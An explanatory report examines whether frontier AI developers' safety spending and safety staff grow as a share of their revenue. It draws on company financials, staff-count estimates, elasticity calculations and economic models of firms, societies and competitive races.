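# Does the safety share of AI developers' spending rise as their revenue grows?

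## What counts as safety spending, and how its share is measured

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; others include Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. These companies put some of their staff, money and computing power into making AI less dangerous. The safety share is the fraction of a resource that goes to this work, such as safety researchers divided by all employees, or safety spending divided by total spending.

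People disagree about which activities count as safety spending and which total to divide it by, and there are at least six sensible totals. Depending on these choices, the same company's safety share can be rising or falling in the same year.

### What developers spend money on

AI developers spend most of their money on compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. About $4.1 billion of that went on research compute, which is used to run experiments and train new models, and $2.7 billion on inference, which is running finished models to answer customers' requests. Staff and everything else accounted for the remaining $2.9 billion. Epoch AI calls the estimate somewhat speculative because it relies on press reports of Anthropic's projections. But the pattern is similar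 at two smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the stock market. Research compute was 45 per cent of spending at MiniMax and 59 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 42 per cent at Anthropic.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only about a tenth of that to the final training runs of released models. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. A safety team that wants to run experiments needs chips from this same pool, so it competes for them with every other research team.

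*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces better AI. Nothing in that loop makes safety work grow too, which is why people ask whether it keeps pace. People in the industry have long had this concern. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). Anthropic now faces the same charge. In October 2026, it listed for investors the risk that employees who joined for the safety mission might leave if they came to feel the company was no longer living up to it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Three months earlier, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, had asked the US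 government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A developer's safety share can fall without the developer neglecting safety. A method for detecting deception in a model costs the same to invent whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a developer might need less safety research per dollar of revenue as it grows. But the difficulty of safety research arguably depends on how capable the models are, and capability has been growing with compute. If so, it makes more sense to compare safety research with research staff or research compute, and revenue matters mainly because it pays for them.

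### Narrow and broad safety work

Narrow safety work is research aimed at severe risks. It consists of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), oversight (checking what models do when people cannot follow every step) and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Broad safety work also includes misuse prevention, content moderation, security and safety policy. Much of this additional work is on safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and enforcement that limit harm from models already in use.

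Training a model to follow instructions is hard to classify as either safety or ordinary product work, because a model that ignores its instructions is both a hazard and a bad product. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's operation in the Americas, said business customers want to know, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?", and Anthropic's executives told Kahn that a model's reliability is almost inseparable from its safety. If they are right, much of ordinary model training counts as alignment, and any developer with satisfied customers has a large safety share. A stricter rule would count only work that a company would not do for commercial reasons alone. That rule is closer to what people worry about, but an outsider cannot apply it without knowing what the company would otherwise have done. It also excludes research that is both profitable and useful against severe risks.

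Security spending is also hard to classify. Engineers who prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, protect the public if the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. They also protect customer data and the payroll, as they would at a bank. A developer could count all of their work as safety spending, none of it, or a fraction it chooses itself.

The categories also overlap in work on content moderation and misuse. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told Kahn that the company removes some hazardous material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, from its training data. It also uses classifiers, which are separate AI models, to screen users' questions and Claude's answers. It employs people to probe for weaknesses and has a threat-intelligence group that investigates suspicious users. Keeping virology papers out of the training data addresses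 a severe risk, and many researchers would call it narrow safety work, but few would say the same of a hate speech filter, even though the same department may run both.

Unlike narrow research, safeguards automatically require more work as the number of requests grows. More customers bring more violators to catch and more traffic for classifiers to screen. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies. Because of this growing workload, spending on safeguards tends to rise with sales even if management gives safety no new priority.

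Whether the safety share rises or falls can depend on what counts as safety work. In an invented example, a developer grows from 1,000 employees to 5,000. Its safety researchers increase from 50 to 150, and its security, moderation and policy staff from 50 to 450. The safety share of staff falls from 5 to 3 per cent if only the researchers count, but rises from 10 to 12 per cent if security, moderation and policy staff are included. The company and its critics could therefore each cite an accurate figure that suits them.

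### Six possible denominators

The total underneath the fraction can mislead just as easily, because each candidate moves for reasons of its own.

| Denominator | What the share describes | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | The place of safety in the whole company | Hiring in sales, support and administration |
| Research staff | The division of scientific effort | Where the company draws the line between research and engineering |
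| Total compute | Safety's portion of all chips | Customer demand, which drives inference |
| Research compute | Safety's portion of the chips for experiments and training | A few very large training runs |
| Total cost | Safety's portion of the budget | Chip prices and the value of employees' shares |
| Revenue | Safety effort relative to commercial success | New customers, prices and accounting rules |

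The gap between the staff measures has probably widened as developers have built sales forces. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17 to 31 per cent of open positions at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Job postings are an imperfect guide to a company's current staff, because they show only whom it wants to hire, and one listing can lead to ten hires or none. Still, if a company keeps hiring in those proportions for long, researchers will become a smaller share of its workforce.

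Safety staff can shrink as a share of all staff while growing as a share of researchers. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, including 400 researchers, 60 of whom work on safety. It grows to 4,000 staff, including 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom work on safety. Safety's share of researchers rises from 15 to 20 per cent, but its share of all staff falls from 6 to 5 per cent. This happens whenever the safety group grows faster than research but slower than the company; here the safety group grew 3.3-fold, research 2.5-fold and the company 4-fold. The share of researchers is more relevant to someone who fears that safety research is losing ground to capabilities research, while someone who fears that commercial staff will come to dominate the company's decisions has reason to look at the share of all staff.

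The safety share of compute also depends on which total it is measured against. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A safety team that received a constant fraction of OpenAI's research compute would therefore have received a smaller fraction of its total compute in 2025 than in 2024.

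Comparisons between companies are even harder. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, and Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that many OpenAI employees do support jobs whose counterparts at Google are not counted as AI staff. A safety team of the same size would therefore appear to be a larger share of DeepMind's staff. Companies also count revenue differently. When a cloud company such as Amazon resells Anthropic's models, Anthropic books the entire sale as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20 per cent share of what Microsoft earned from such sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The same safety spending would therefore have looked larger relative to OpenAI's revenue than to Anthropic's.

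### How fast the totals have grown

The safety share rises only if the safety figure grows faster than the total it is divided by. If a safety team doubles in size while the company triples, the team's share falls to two thirds of what it was. At frontier developers, these totals have grown very fast.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue run rate | $87 million (January 2024) | $1 billion (December) | $9 billion (December) | $81 billion (October) |
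| Anthropic, staff | under 200 (late in the year) | 940 (December) | 2,300 (December) | 5,300 (September) |
| Anthropic, compute spending | $433 million | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $9.9 billion (third quarter alone) |
| OpenAI, revenue run rate | $1 billion | $5 billion (end of year) | $13 billion (August) | over $40 billion (August) |
| OpenAI, compute spending | no figure | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion (planned) |
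| OpenAI, compute in gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | no figure |

A run rate takes a company's recent revenue, often a single month's, and scales it up to a full year. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, its run rate is much higher than its actual revenue for the year. It ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was about $4.5 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives its run rates through the end of 2025, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the October 2026 figure.

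Revenue from the accounts is a safer measure of growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). The company took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

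Anthropic's workforce grew much more slowly than its sales. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. Even if the safety share of staff had stayed constant, the number of safety staff per dollar of revenue would have fallen by almost four fifths. The headcounts differ in quality because Kahn gave rounded numbers for 2023 and 2025, while the 2024 and 2026 counts come from EconoTimes's summary of the company's filing.

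Compute spending has kept closer to revenue. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the growth at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 per cent in the second. That spending included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost markedly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Part of the increase therefore went to higher prices rather than more chips, so dollars are an unreliable measure of compute.

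The sources conflict on both compute and revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) put OpenAI's 2025 compute spending at around three times its 2024 level, but later figures of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025 make it 2.4 times. Anthropic spent about 42 per cent as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025, yet OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year. Epoch AI suggests that cheaper chips, growth late in the year or different accounting could explain the gap, and notes that OpenAI may not be a neutral judge of a rival. OpenAI's latest revenue is also uncertain. You and Bye put it at a run rate of just over $40 billion in August 2026, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave about $70 billion in late November. Either revenue grew unusually fast that autumn or the two figures measure different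 things.

OpenAI's headcount is harder to determine. It reached the thousands by 2025, though DeepMind's was still much larger, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). The forum post *Trends in economic inputs to AI* extrapolates past hiring to 7,400 employees at OpenAI in 2027 and 37,000 in 2030, or growth of about 1.7 times a year. The same method gives nearly threefold annual growth for Anthropic.

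Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have no comparable revenue series because both operate inside larger companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind had computing power equivalent to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, and SpaceXAI had the equivalent of 615,000. OpenAI had about 1.7 million. Because the range for DeepMind is so wide, an outsider who knew exactly how many chips its safety teams use could still be unsure of their share of its compute by a factor of two and a half.

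### The revenue elasticity

Economists compare growth rates of this kind with an elasticity. The revenue elasticity of safety spending is the percentage change in safety spending that goes with a one per cent change in revenue. Above 1, safety spending rises as a share of revenue. At exactly 1 the share stays constant, and between 0 and 1 it falls even though the company spends more on safety than before. For large changes the calculation uses natural logarithms:

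elasticity = ln(safety after ÷ safety before) ÷ ln(revenue after ÷ revenue before)

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in one year. Suppose, as an invented example, that its safety staff tripled over the same year. The elasticity would be the logarithm of 3 divided by the logarithm of 14 (1.10/2.64), or about 0.42. Safety staff would then grow by about a third with each doubling of revenue, and safety staff per dollar of revenue would fall to 3/14, or about a fifth, of its starting level.

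This is less damning than it sounds, because Anthropic's spending as a whole also grew more slowly than its revenue, which rose 14-fold, as one would expect when a business starts to cover its costs. Personnel expenses rose by 486 per cent between the two half-years, to $3.152 billion, an elasticity of 0.67. Total operating costs can be calculated from revenue and the operating losses that Nolan reported, $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 and $693 million a year later. They rose 5.2-fold, from about $3.3 billion to $17 billion, an elasticity of 0.62.

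It is therefore informative to compare the elasticity of safety spending with 0.62 as well as with 1. If Anthropic's safety budget had grown eightfold, its elasticity would have been 0.79. Safety's share of revenue would have fallen by more than two fifths, while its share of total cost would have risen by about half. If the budget had grown only threefold, both shares would have fallen.

An elasticity calculated from two dates does not establish that revenue caused the change in safety spending, because a new law or a frightening incident could have moved the safety budget in the same year. A low elasticity during a surge in sales may also be partly due to a delay in hiring, since a company can sign up customers within weeks but needs months to recruit researchers. Only a longer series can show whether safety spending later catches up.

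### The proposal to spend a third

The elasticity describes a trend, not how much safety spending would be enough. The best-known target dates from October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other academics called on companies and other funders of AI to devote at least a third of their budgets to safety and ethics, as The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* reported. The target applied only to research and development budgets, and the group repeated it when the journal *Science* published their paper in 2024. Also in October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement asking leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion (IDAIS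 2023).

The case for one third rested on how fast AI was advancing and how much of the safety problem remained unsolved. Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than the precautions (Insurance Journal, 2023). The IDAIS statement argued that adequate safety would take immense research progress, because systems have to follow their designers' intent, withstand both attackers and rare failures, and remain under human control. The exact fraction doesn't follow from these arguments and is a judgement about priorities. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

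The proposal would have meant OpenAI spending about $1.7 billion in 2024, a third of its research compute budget and more than three times what it spent on the final training runs of its released models. At Anthropic in 2025, a third of research compute would have been nearly $1.4 billion, excluding salaries. That is 14 per cent of the company's total spending and 30 per cent of its revenue, so anyone who quotes "a third" without saying of what can be off by a factor of two. OpenAI's 2023 pledge used a different base: it promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then.

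A fixed fraction has the advantage that safety budgets must grow in proportion to research budgets, but it also gives companies a reason to relabel other spending as safety. A developer that has to reach a third can hire alignment researchers, or it can count its work on instruction-following, data security and hate-speech filters as safety. The 2023 wording leaves room for this, since Bengio and his co-authors counted "ethical use" along with safety, whereas the IDAIS statement named only AI safety. No frontier developer is known to publish consistent figures for safety spending over time under either definition.

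## What economic models predict

Economists have modelled how much people spend on safety as they grow richer, and how many precautions rivals take in a race. The models make opposite predictions, mainly because they describe different decision-makers. A society that values its citizens' lives tends to spend a rising share of its income on protecting them, whereas a company that counts only its own losses tends to raise safety spending more slowly than revenue. The models show what would have to be true for AI developers' safety share to rise, but they cannot show which way it has moved, because none of them uses a frontier developer's accounts.

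### Reasons for a rise and for a fall

Three arguments predict a rising share and four predict a falling one.

| Argument | How it works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise: richer people value survival more | Extra consumption matters less as income grows, but extra years of life keep their value | The share stays flat or falls at developers whose owners and managers have become very rich |
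| Rise: a larger firm has more to lose | A disaster would destroy a more valuable business | Safety spending does not respond when a developer's value jumps |
| Rise: customers and regulators demand more | Buyers and public authorities make safety a condition of doing business | Developers with demanding customers or strict regulators spend no larger a share than others |
| Fall: competition | Chips and staff used for safety could have brought the next model out sooner | The share holds steady or rises when rivals close the gap |
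| Fall: harm to outsiders | A company ignores losses that other people bear | Spending stays the same after a law makes companies pay for more of the harm |
| Fall: the same cost at any scale | Research, once done, protects new customers at no extra cost | Safety research grows in step with sales even when the models become no more dangerous |
| Fall: a shortage of qualified people | Budgets can grow faster than the number of people able to use them | Safety posts fill as quickly as other research posts, at similar pay |

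Several of these forces can act at once, so a change in the share is not enough to identify its cause. If a developer signs up cautious business customers just as a rival catches up, the two effects might offset each other and leave its share constant.

### A small model of one firm

A simple model shows how these forces combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

A firm chooses its safety spending, S. A disaster would cost the firm L, and its expected loss (the cost multiplied by the probability) is kL/S^b. Here k stands for how dangerous the technology is and b for how well safety spending works: raising S by one per cent cuts the expected loss by about b per cent. The firm minimises the sum of what it spends and what it expects to lose:

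S + kL/S^b

One more dollar of safety spending saves the firm bkL/S^(1+b) in expected losses. The firm keeps spending until that saving has fallen to one dollar, which gives:

S = (bkL)^(1/(1+b))

Suppose the possible loss L is proportional to R^t, where R is revenue. Doubling revenue then doubles the possible loss if t is 1 and quadruples it if t is 2. Safety spending grows as R^(t/(1+b)), so its revenue elasticity is t/(1+b). The safety share of revenue rises with revenue only if t is greater than 1 + b.

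| t | b | Elasticity | Safety spending after a tenfold rise in revenue | Safety share of revenue, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | unchanged | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 2.2 times | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.6 times | 46% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 times | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 22 times | 215% |

With t and b both equal to 1, a firm with ten times the revenue spends about 3.2 times as much on safety. Its safety share and its chance of disaster both fall by a factor of about 3.2, so it is safer despite the smaller share. The table also shows that safety spending grows more slowly with revenue when it is more effective, because a modest increase is enough to protect a much larger business.

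If t and b were both 1, Anthropic's 14-fold revenue growth would have raised its safety spending 3.7-fold, less than the 5.2-fold rise in its total costs. With t at 1, safety spending would have kept up with total costs only if b was about 0.6 or lower.

These results depend on k staying constant, which is doubtful for AI. If the danger grows with revenue to the power d, because revenue pays for more capable models, the elasticity becomes (t + d)/(1 + b). With t = b = 1, the share rises only if d is greater than 1, meaning that the danger grows faster than revenue.

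The model so far fits research better than safeguards, whose workload grows with sales. If protection depends on spending per dollar of revenue, S/R replaces S in the expected loss, and the elasticity becomes (t + b)/(1 + b), which equals 1 at t = 1 for any b. Safeguards would then keep a constant share of revenue while safety research's share fell, so a developer's spending on broad safety work would decline less as a share of revenue than its spending on narrow safety work.

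If a shortage of safety researchers makes their pay four times as high as it would otherwise be, a firm with b = 1 spends twice as much on safety but employs half as many of them. Safety's share of its costs could then rise while safety's share of its staff fell.

The formula fails when S is very small, because it would give a probability above 1. It also assumes that the firm can always afford the spending it wants. A developer that is losing money might spend less and catch up once it becomes profitable. Statistical studies of other industries have tried to measure this effect.

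The largest gap is that nobody knows k or b. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. In Gan's scenario, a developer that put all its compute into safety research would need 17 months to make its most capable model acceptably safe, and it has at most 30 months before the deadline for that model. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take 34 months and the developer would miss the deadline.

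### What a society would spend

The best-developed case for a rising share comes from health care. Americans spent 5.2 per cent of their resources on health in 1950 and 15.4 per cent in 2000. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that this was a rational response to growing income. In their basic model, a planner divides income between consumption and health care, which lengthens life. Lifetime well-being is the number of years a person lives multiplied by the well-being of each year. If s is the share of income spent on health, the best choice satisfies:

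s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of life expectancy to health spending) ÷ (elasticity of yearly well-being to consumption)

As people get richer, the bottom elasticity falls, because a third car improves a year of life less than the first, while an extra year of life still adds a whole year. The health share therefore rises unless the returns to medical spending fall even faster. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, health spending would eventually stop rising. Hall and Jones judged that medical returns decline slowly, and most of their projections put the health share above 30 per cent by the middle of this century.

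How strongly the share rises depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar declines. Economists measure this with γ, the percentage fall in that value when consumption rises by one per cent. If γ is 2, doubling consumption more than quadruples the value of a year of life. In the small model, t is then at least 2, so the society's safety share rises as long as b is below 1.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies similar reasoning to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. In its model, technology makes people richer but also raises the yearly chance of catastrophe, which a planner can lower by giving up some consumption. At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and the future is worth less to them. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts giving up consumption, and the share of potential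 consumption given up then climbs towards 100 per cent. People still consume more each year, because technology grows faster than the sacrifice. If γ is above 1, the danger fades quickly enough to leave humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain eventually.

In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the planner makes no sacrifice for safety until about 2049. They chose some of the numbers for clarity, so the date means little. The pattern still matters when interpreting a few years of safety budgets, because a share close to zero today is compatible with a very large one later. A 2025 version of the paper concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero, partly because wealth makes people willing to pay for safety.

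Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates a level of spending for society as a whole. His formula multiplies three numbers:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, or some 180 times yearly consumption. Jones takes a 1 per cent risk of extinction and cautiously assumes that spending 1 per cent more on reducing that risk lowers it by 0.01 per cent of its size. Multiplying these figures (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives an optimal spending level of 1.8 per cent of national income. His full model uses less cautious assumptions, under which money could remove at most half of the risk and spending an entire year's income would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending level is then 15.8 per cent of income every year for a decade, even without valuing future generations.

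The right amount to spend is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the risk lowers it to 8.3 per cent, and doubling the risk raises it to 23.2 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the average was 8.1 per cent, but in a third of them the right amount was zero because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure. Even at the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner in their model would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, and they call current underinvestment "colossal". However, the 10 per cent is what a society would pay to remove the danger completely, and research with uncertain results is worth less.

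According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), standard models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. But the reasoning behind these models does not easily apply to companies. People value extra money less as they get richer, while a company that maximises profit values its hundredth billion as much as its first. A developer would behave like Hall and Jones's planner only if the people who control it put survival ahead of profit. Even that might not be enough. A commenter in the 2019 forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that people, however rich, may fund dangerous technology because they fear falling behind a rival.

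### Losses that a company does not bear

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. Their loss from a disaster cannot exceed the company's value, however many people the disaster harms.

A company can stand to lose far less from a disaster than the public does. By Jones's figures, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, or about $34 trillion to a population of 340 million. For the shareholders of a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $10 billion, 3,400 times smaller. In the small model with b = 1, safety spending rises with the square root of the loss, so the company would spend about one fifty-eighth of what it would if it bore the whole loss. Jones writes that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities", meaning effects on outsiders, and asks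 whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

The same limit makes a rising share less likely. Once a disaster would wipe out the company, the company's possible loss grows only as fast as its value. If that value grows as fast as revenue, t is 1 and the safety share falls for any b above zero. If investors pay less per dollar of revenue as growth slows, t is below 1.

An important exception is a young developer whose models are becoming more dangerous. Suppose it could at first lose only 1 per cent of its value in an accident, but its value and revenue then grow tenfold while its models become dangerous enough to destroy the company. Its possible loss grows a thousandfold, so t is 3. With b = 1, safety spending rises about 32-fold and the safety share roughly triples. Frontier developers may well be in such a phase, but it ends when the possible loss reaches the company's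 full value.

Founders and managers can lose more than the company is worth, since an extinction-level disaster would kill them too. That gives them a personal reason to spend more on safety than shareholders' interests require. Stricter liability law helps only up to a point, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

### Races between developers

Competition can lead even a cautious company to reduce safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and it chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The parameter e measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers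 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which is ε/n. The two effects balance at:

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. If two teams with μ and e equal to 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

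This model represents safety as a level of precaution and includes neither safety spending nor revenue, so its link to revenue is indirect. A more lucrative market could lower precaution by attracting more competitors or making it worse to lose, but it could also raise precaution if it led to mergers.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that firms sometimes restrain themselves to protect their own profits. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop, and they share a risk of disaster whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a fixed speed. If a disaster happens, the firms lose only their future profits. When the danger is low, they race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with the threshold, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer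 an equilibrium. Keeping pace with the threshold is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their latest capabilities from each other.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three developers. Each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. The model starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff would lower that chance to 6 per cent. These figures follow from the scenario and are not forecasts.

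Gan fixes the safety share of compute at 5 per cent, so the model cannot predict how that share would change. In the model, a higher share gives less protection than one might expect. When Gan forces every developer to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. The developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers. The size of this response is probably exaggerated, because income from customers does not count in the model.

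Race pressure may also affect some companies more than others. In the two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. If companies behave the same way, a leader could raise its safety share while its pursuers cut theirs. Figures from the leader alone would then give too favourable a picture of the industry.

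### When safety brings in revenue

In the small model, safety only prevents losses, but customers may also pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The businesses bear the losses when the chatbot is abusive or gives bad advice. The AI company has no liability, but it still gains from making its AI safer because it can charge higher fees.

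Commercial demand does not produce a rising safety share in this model. The businesses' own preferred level of safety grows with the size of the market to the power 1/(1+β), where β measures how quickly accidents decline as safety training increases. This is the small model's result with t = 1 and b = β, and because the exponent is always below 1, safety grows more slowly than the market. The AI company may do even less, since Tsoy's formulas imply that its safety investment stops growing in a large enough market with a fixed number of businesses. By then the businesses are doing extra safety training themselves, and the AI company's investment mainly saves them part of that expense, a saving that does not depend on market size. The company may also invest less than would be best for the industry, because bargaining over fees gives it only part of the benefit.

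Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it is a better guide to content moderation and reliability than to narrow safety work. It also holds the stakes of each sale constant. Customers would push the safety share up only if each dollar of sales put more at risk as the market grew, which could happen if businesses moved from using AI to draft emails to letting it run payment systems.

Regulators could also require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, such a rule never lowers overall safety investment and raises it if the minimum is high enough, but a very strict minimum could drive companies out of the market. Unlike a percentage floor such as the one-third proposal, a fixed minimum would not prevent the safety share of spending from falling, because a developer that already meets it can grow without spending more on safety.

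## Staff counts and job advertisements

Most estimates of safety's share of frontier developers' staff fall between 2 and 4 per cent. The estimates define safety staff differently, and no one is known to have tracked safety staff at a single company for several years using the same definition and method. The figures therefore give a rough idea of the size of the safety share but little evidence of whether it is rising or falling.

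Only a few figures come from the developers themselves, and these appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its later editions, in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades developers' safety practices. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, supplied two more, which Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated the total for four developers in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. A September 2025 count of the whole AI safety field also includes estimates for individual companies.

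| Developer and date | Safety staff | Total staff | Share | Kind of source | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, start of 2024 | about 30 | 770 (2023) | 3.9% | Former employee, via the press | Narrow |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | about 16 of those 30 | no figure | – | Former employee, via the press | Narrow |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | 15 | no figure | – | Outside estimate | Narrow |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | about 200 | about 4,500 | 4.4% | Press report | Undefined, probably broad |
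| Anthropic, September 2025 | 40 | 2,300 (December) | 1.7% | Outside estimate | Narrow |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 30 | no figure | – | Outside estimate | Narrow |
| Meta, September 2025 | 5 | no figure | – | Outside estimate | Narrow |
| xAI, mid-2025 | 4 | no figure | – | Company statement | Broad |
| xAI, March 2026 | 2 or 3 | no figure | – | Press report | Undefined |
| Z.ai, December 2025 | 20 to 30 | no figure | – | Company statement | Broad, with other model training |
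| Z.ai, July 2026 | more than 10 | no figure | – | Company statement | Broad (product safety) |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI, March 2026 | about 373 | over 11,000 | 3.4% | Outside estimate | Undefined |

The totals are uncertain too. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, put OpenAI at 770 employees in 2023, up from 375 that February, and Anthropic at 300. Kahn put Anthropic at under 200 late that year. The total of 4,500 for OpenAI comes from Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an unsigned commentary. Its figure for Anthropic, about 1,500 in March 2026, is out of date, because the company already had 2,300 employees in December 2025.

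Differences in who was counted could explain why the table shows OpenAI's safety staff halving between early 2024 and September 2025, then growing thirteenfold in six months. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The 2025 estimate covers full-time research teams. The figure of 200 has no published definition and probably includes people who work on the safety of current products.

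The two years can still be compared roughly. OpenAI had 30 AGI safety staff among 770 employees in early 2024, so it would have needed about 175 among 4,500 to have the same share in March 2026. If the 200 people reported for that month include moderation and safeguards staff, about 175 of them would have to work on AGI safety for the share to have held. That is unlikely at a company with hundreds of millions of users to monitor, so the share has probably fallen. But if all 200 are researchers on severe risks, the share has risen slightly.

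### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's survey question would avoid most of these problems if every developer answered it in full. For each team that works mainly on technical safety research, the institute asks developers to state whether the work is immediate product safety or forward-looking research, and how many full-time equivalent researchers and engineers do it, counting each person only once. Anyone could then calculate comparable safety shares for each edition of the survey.

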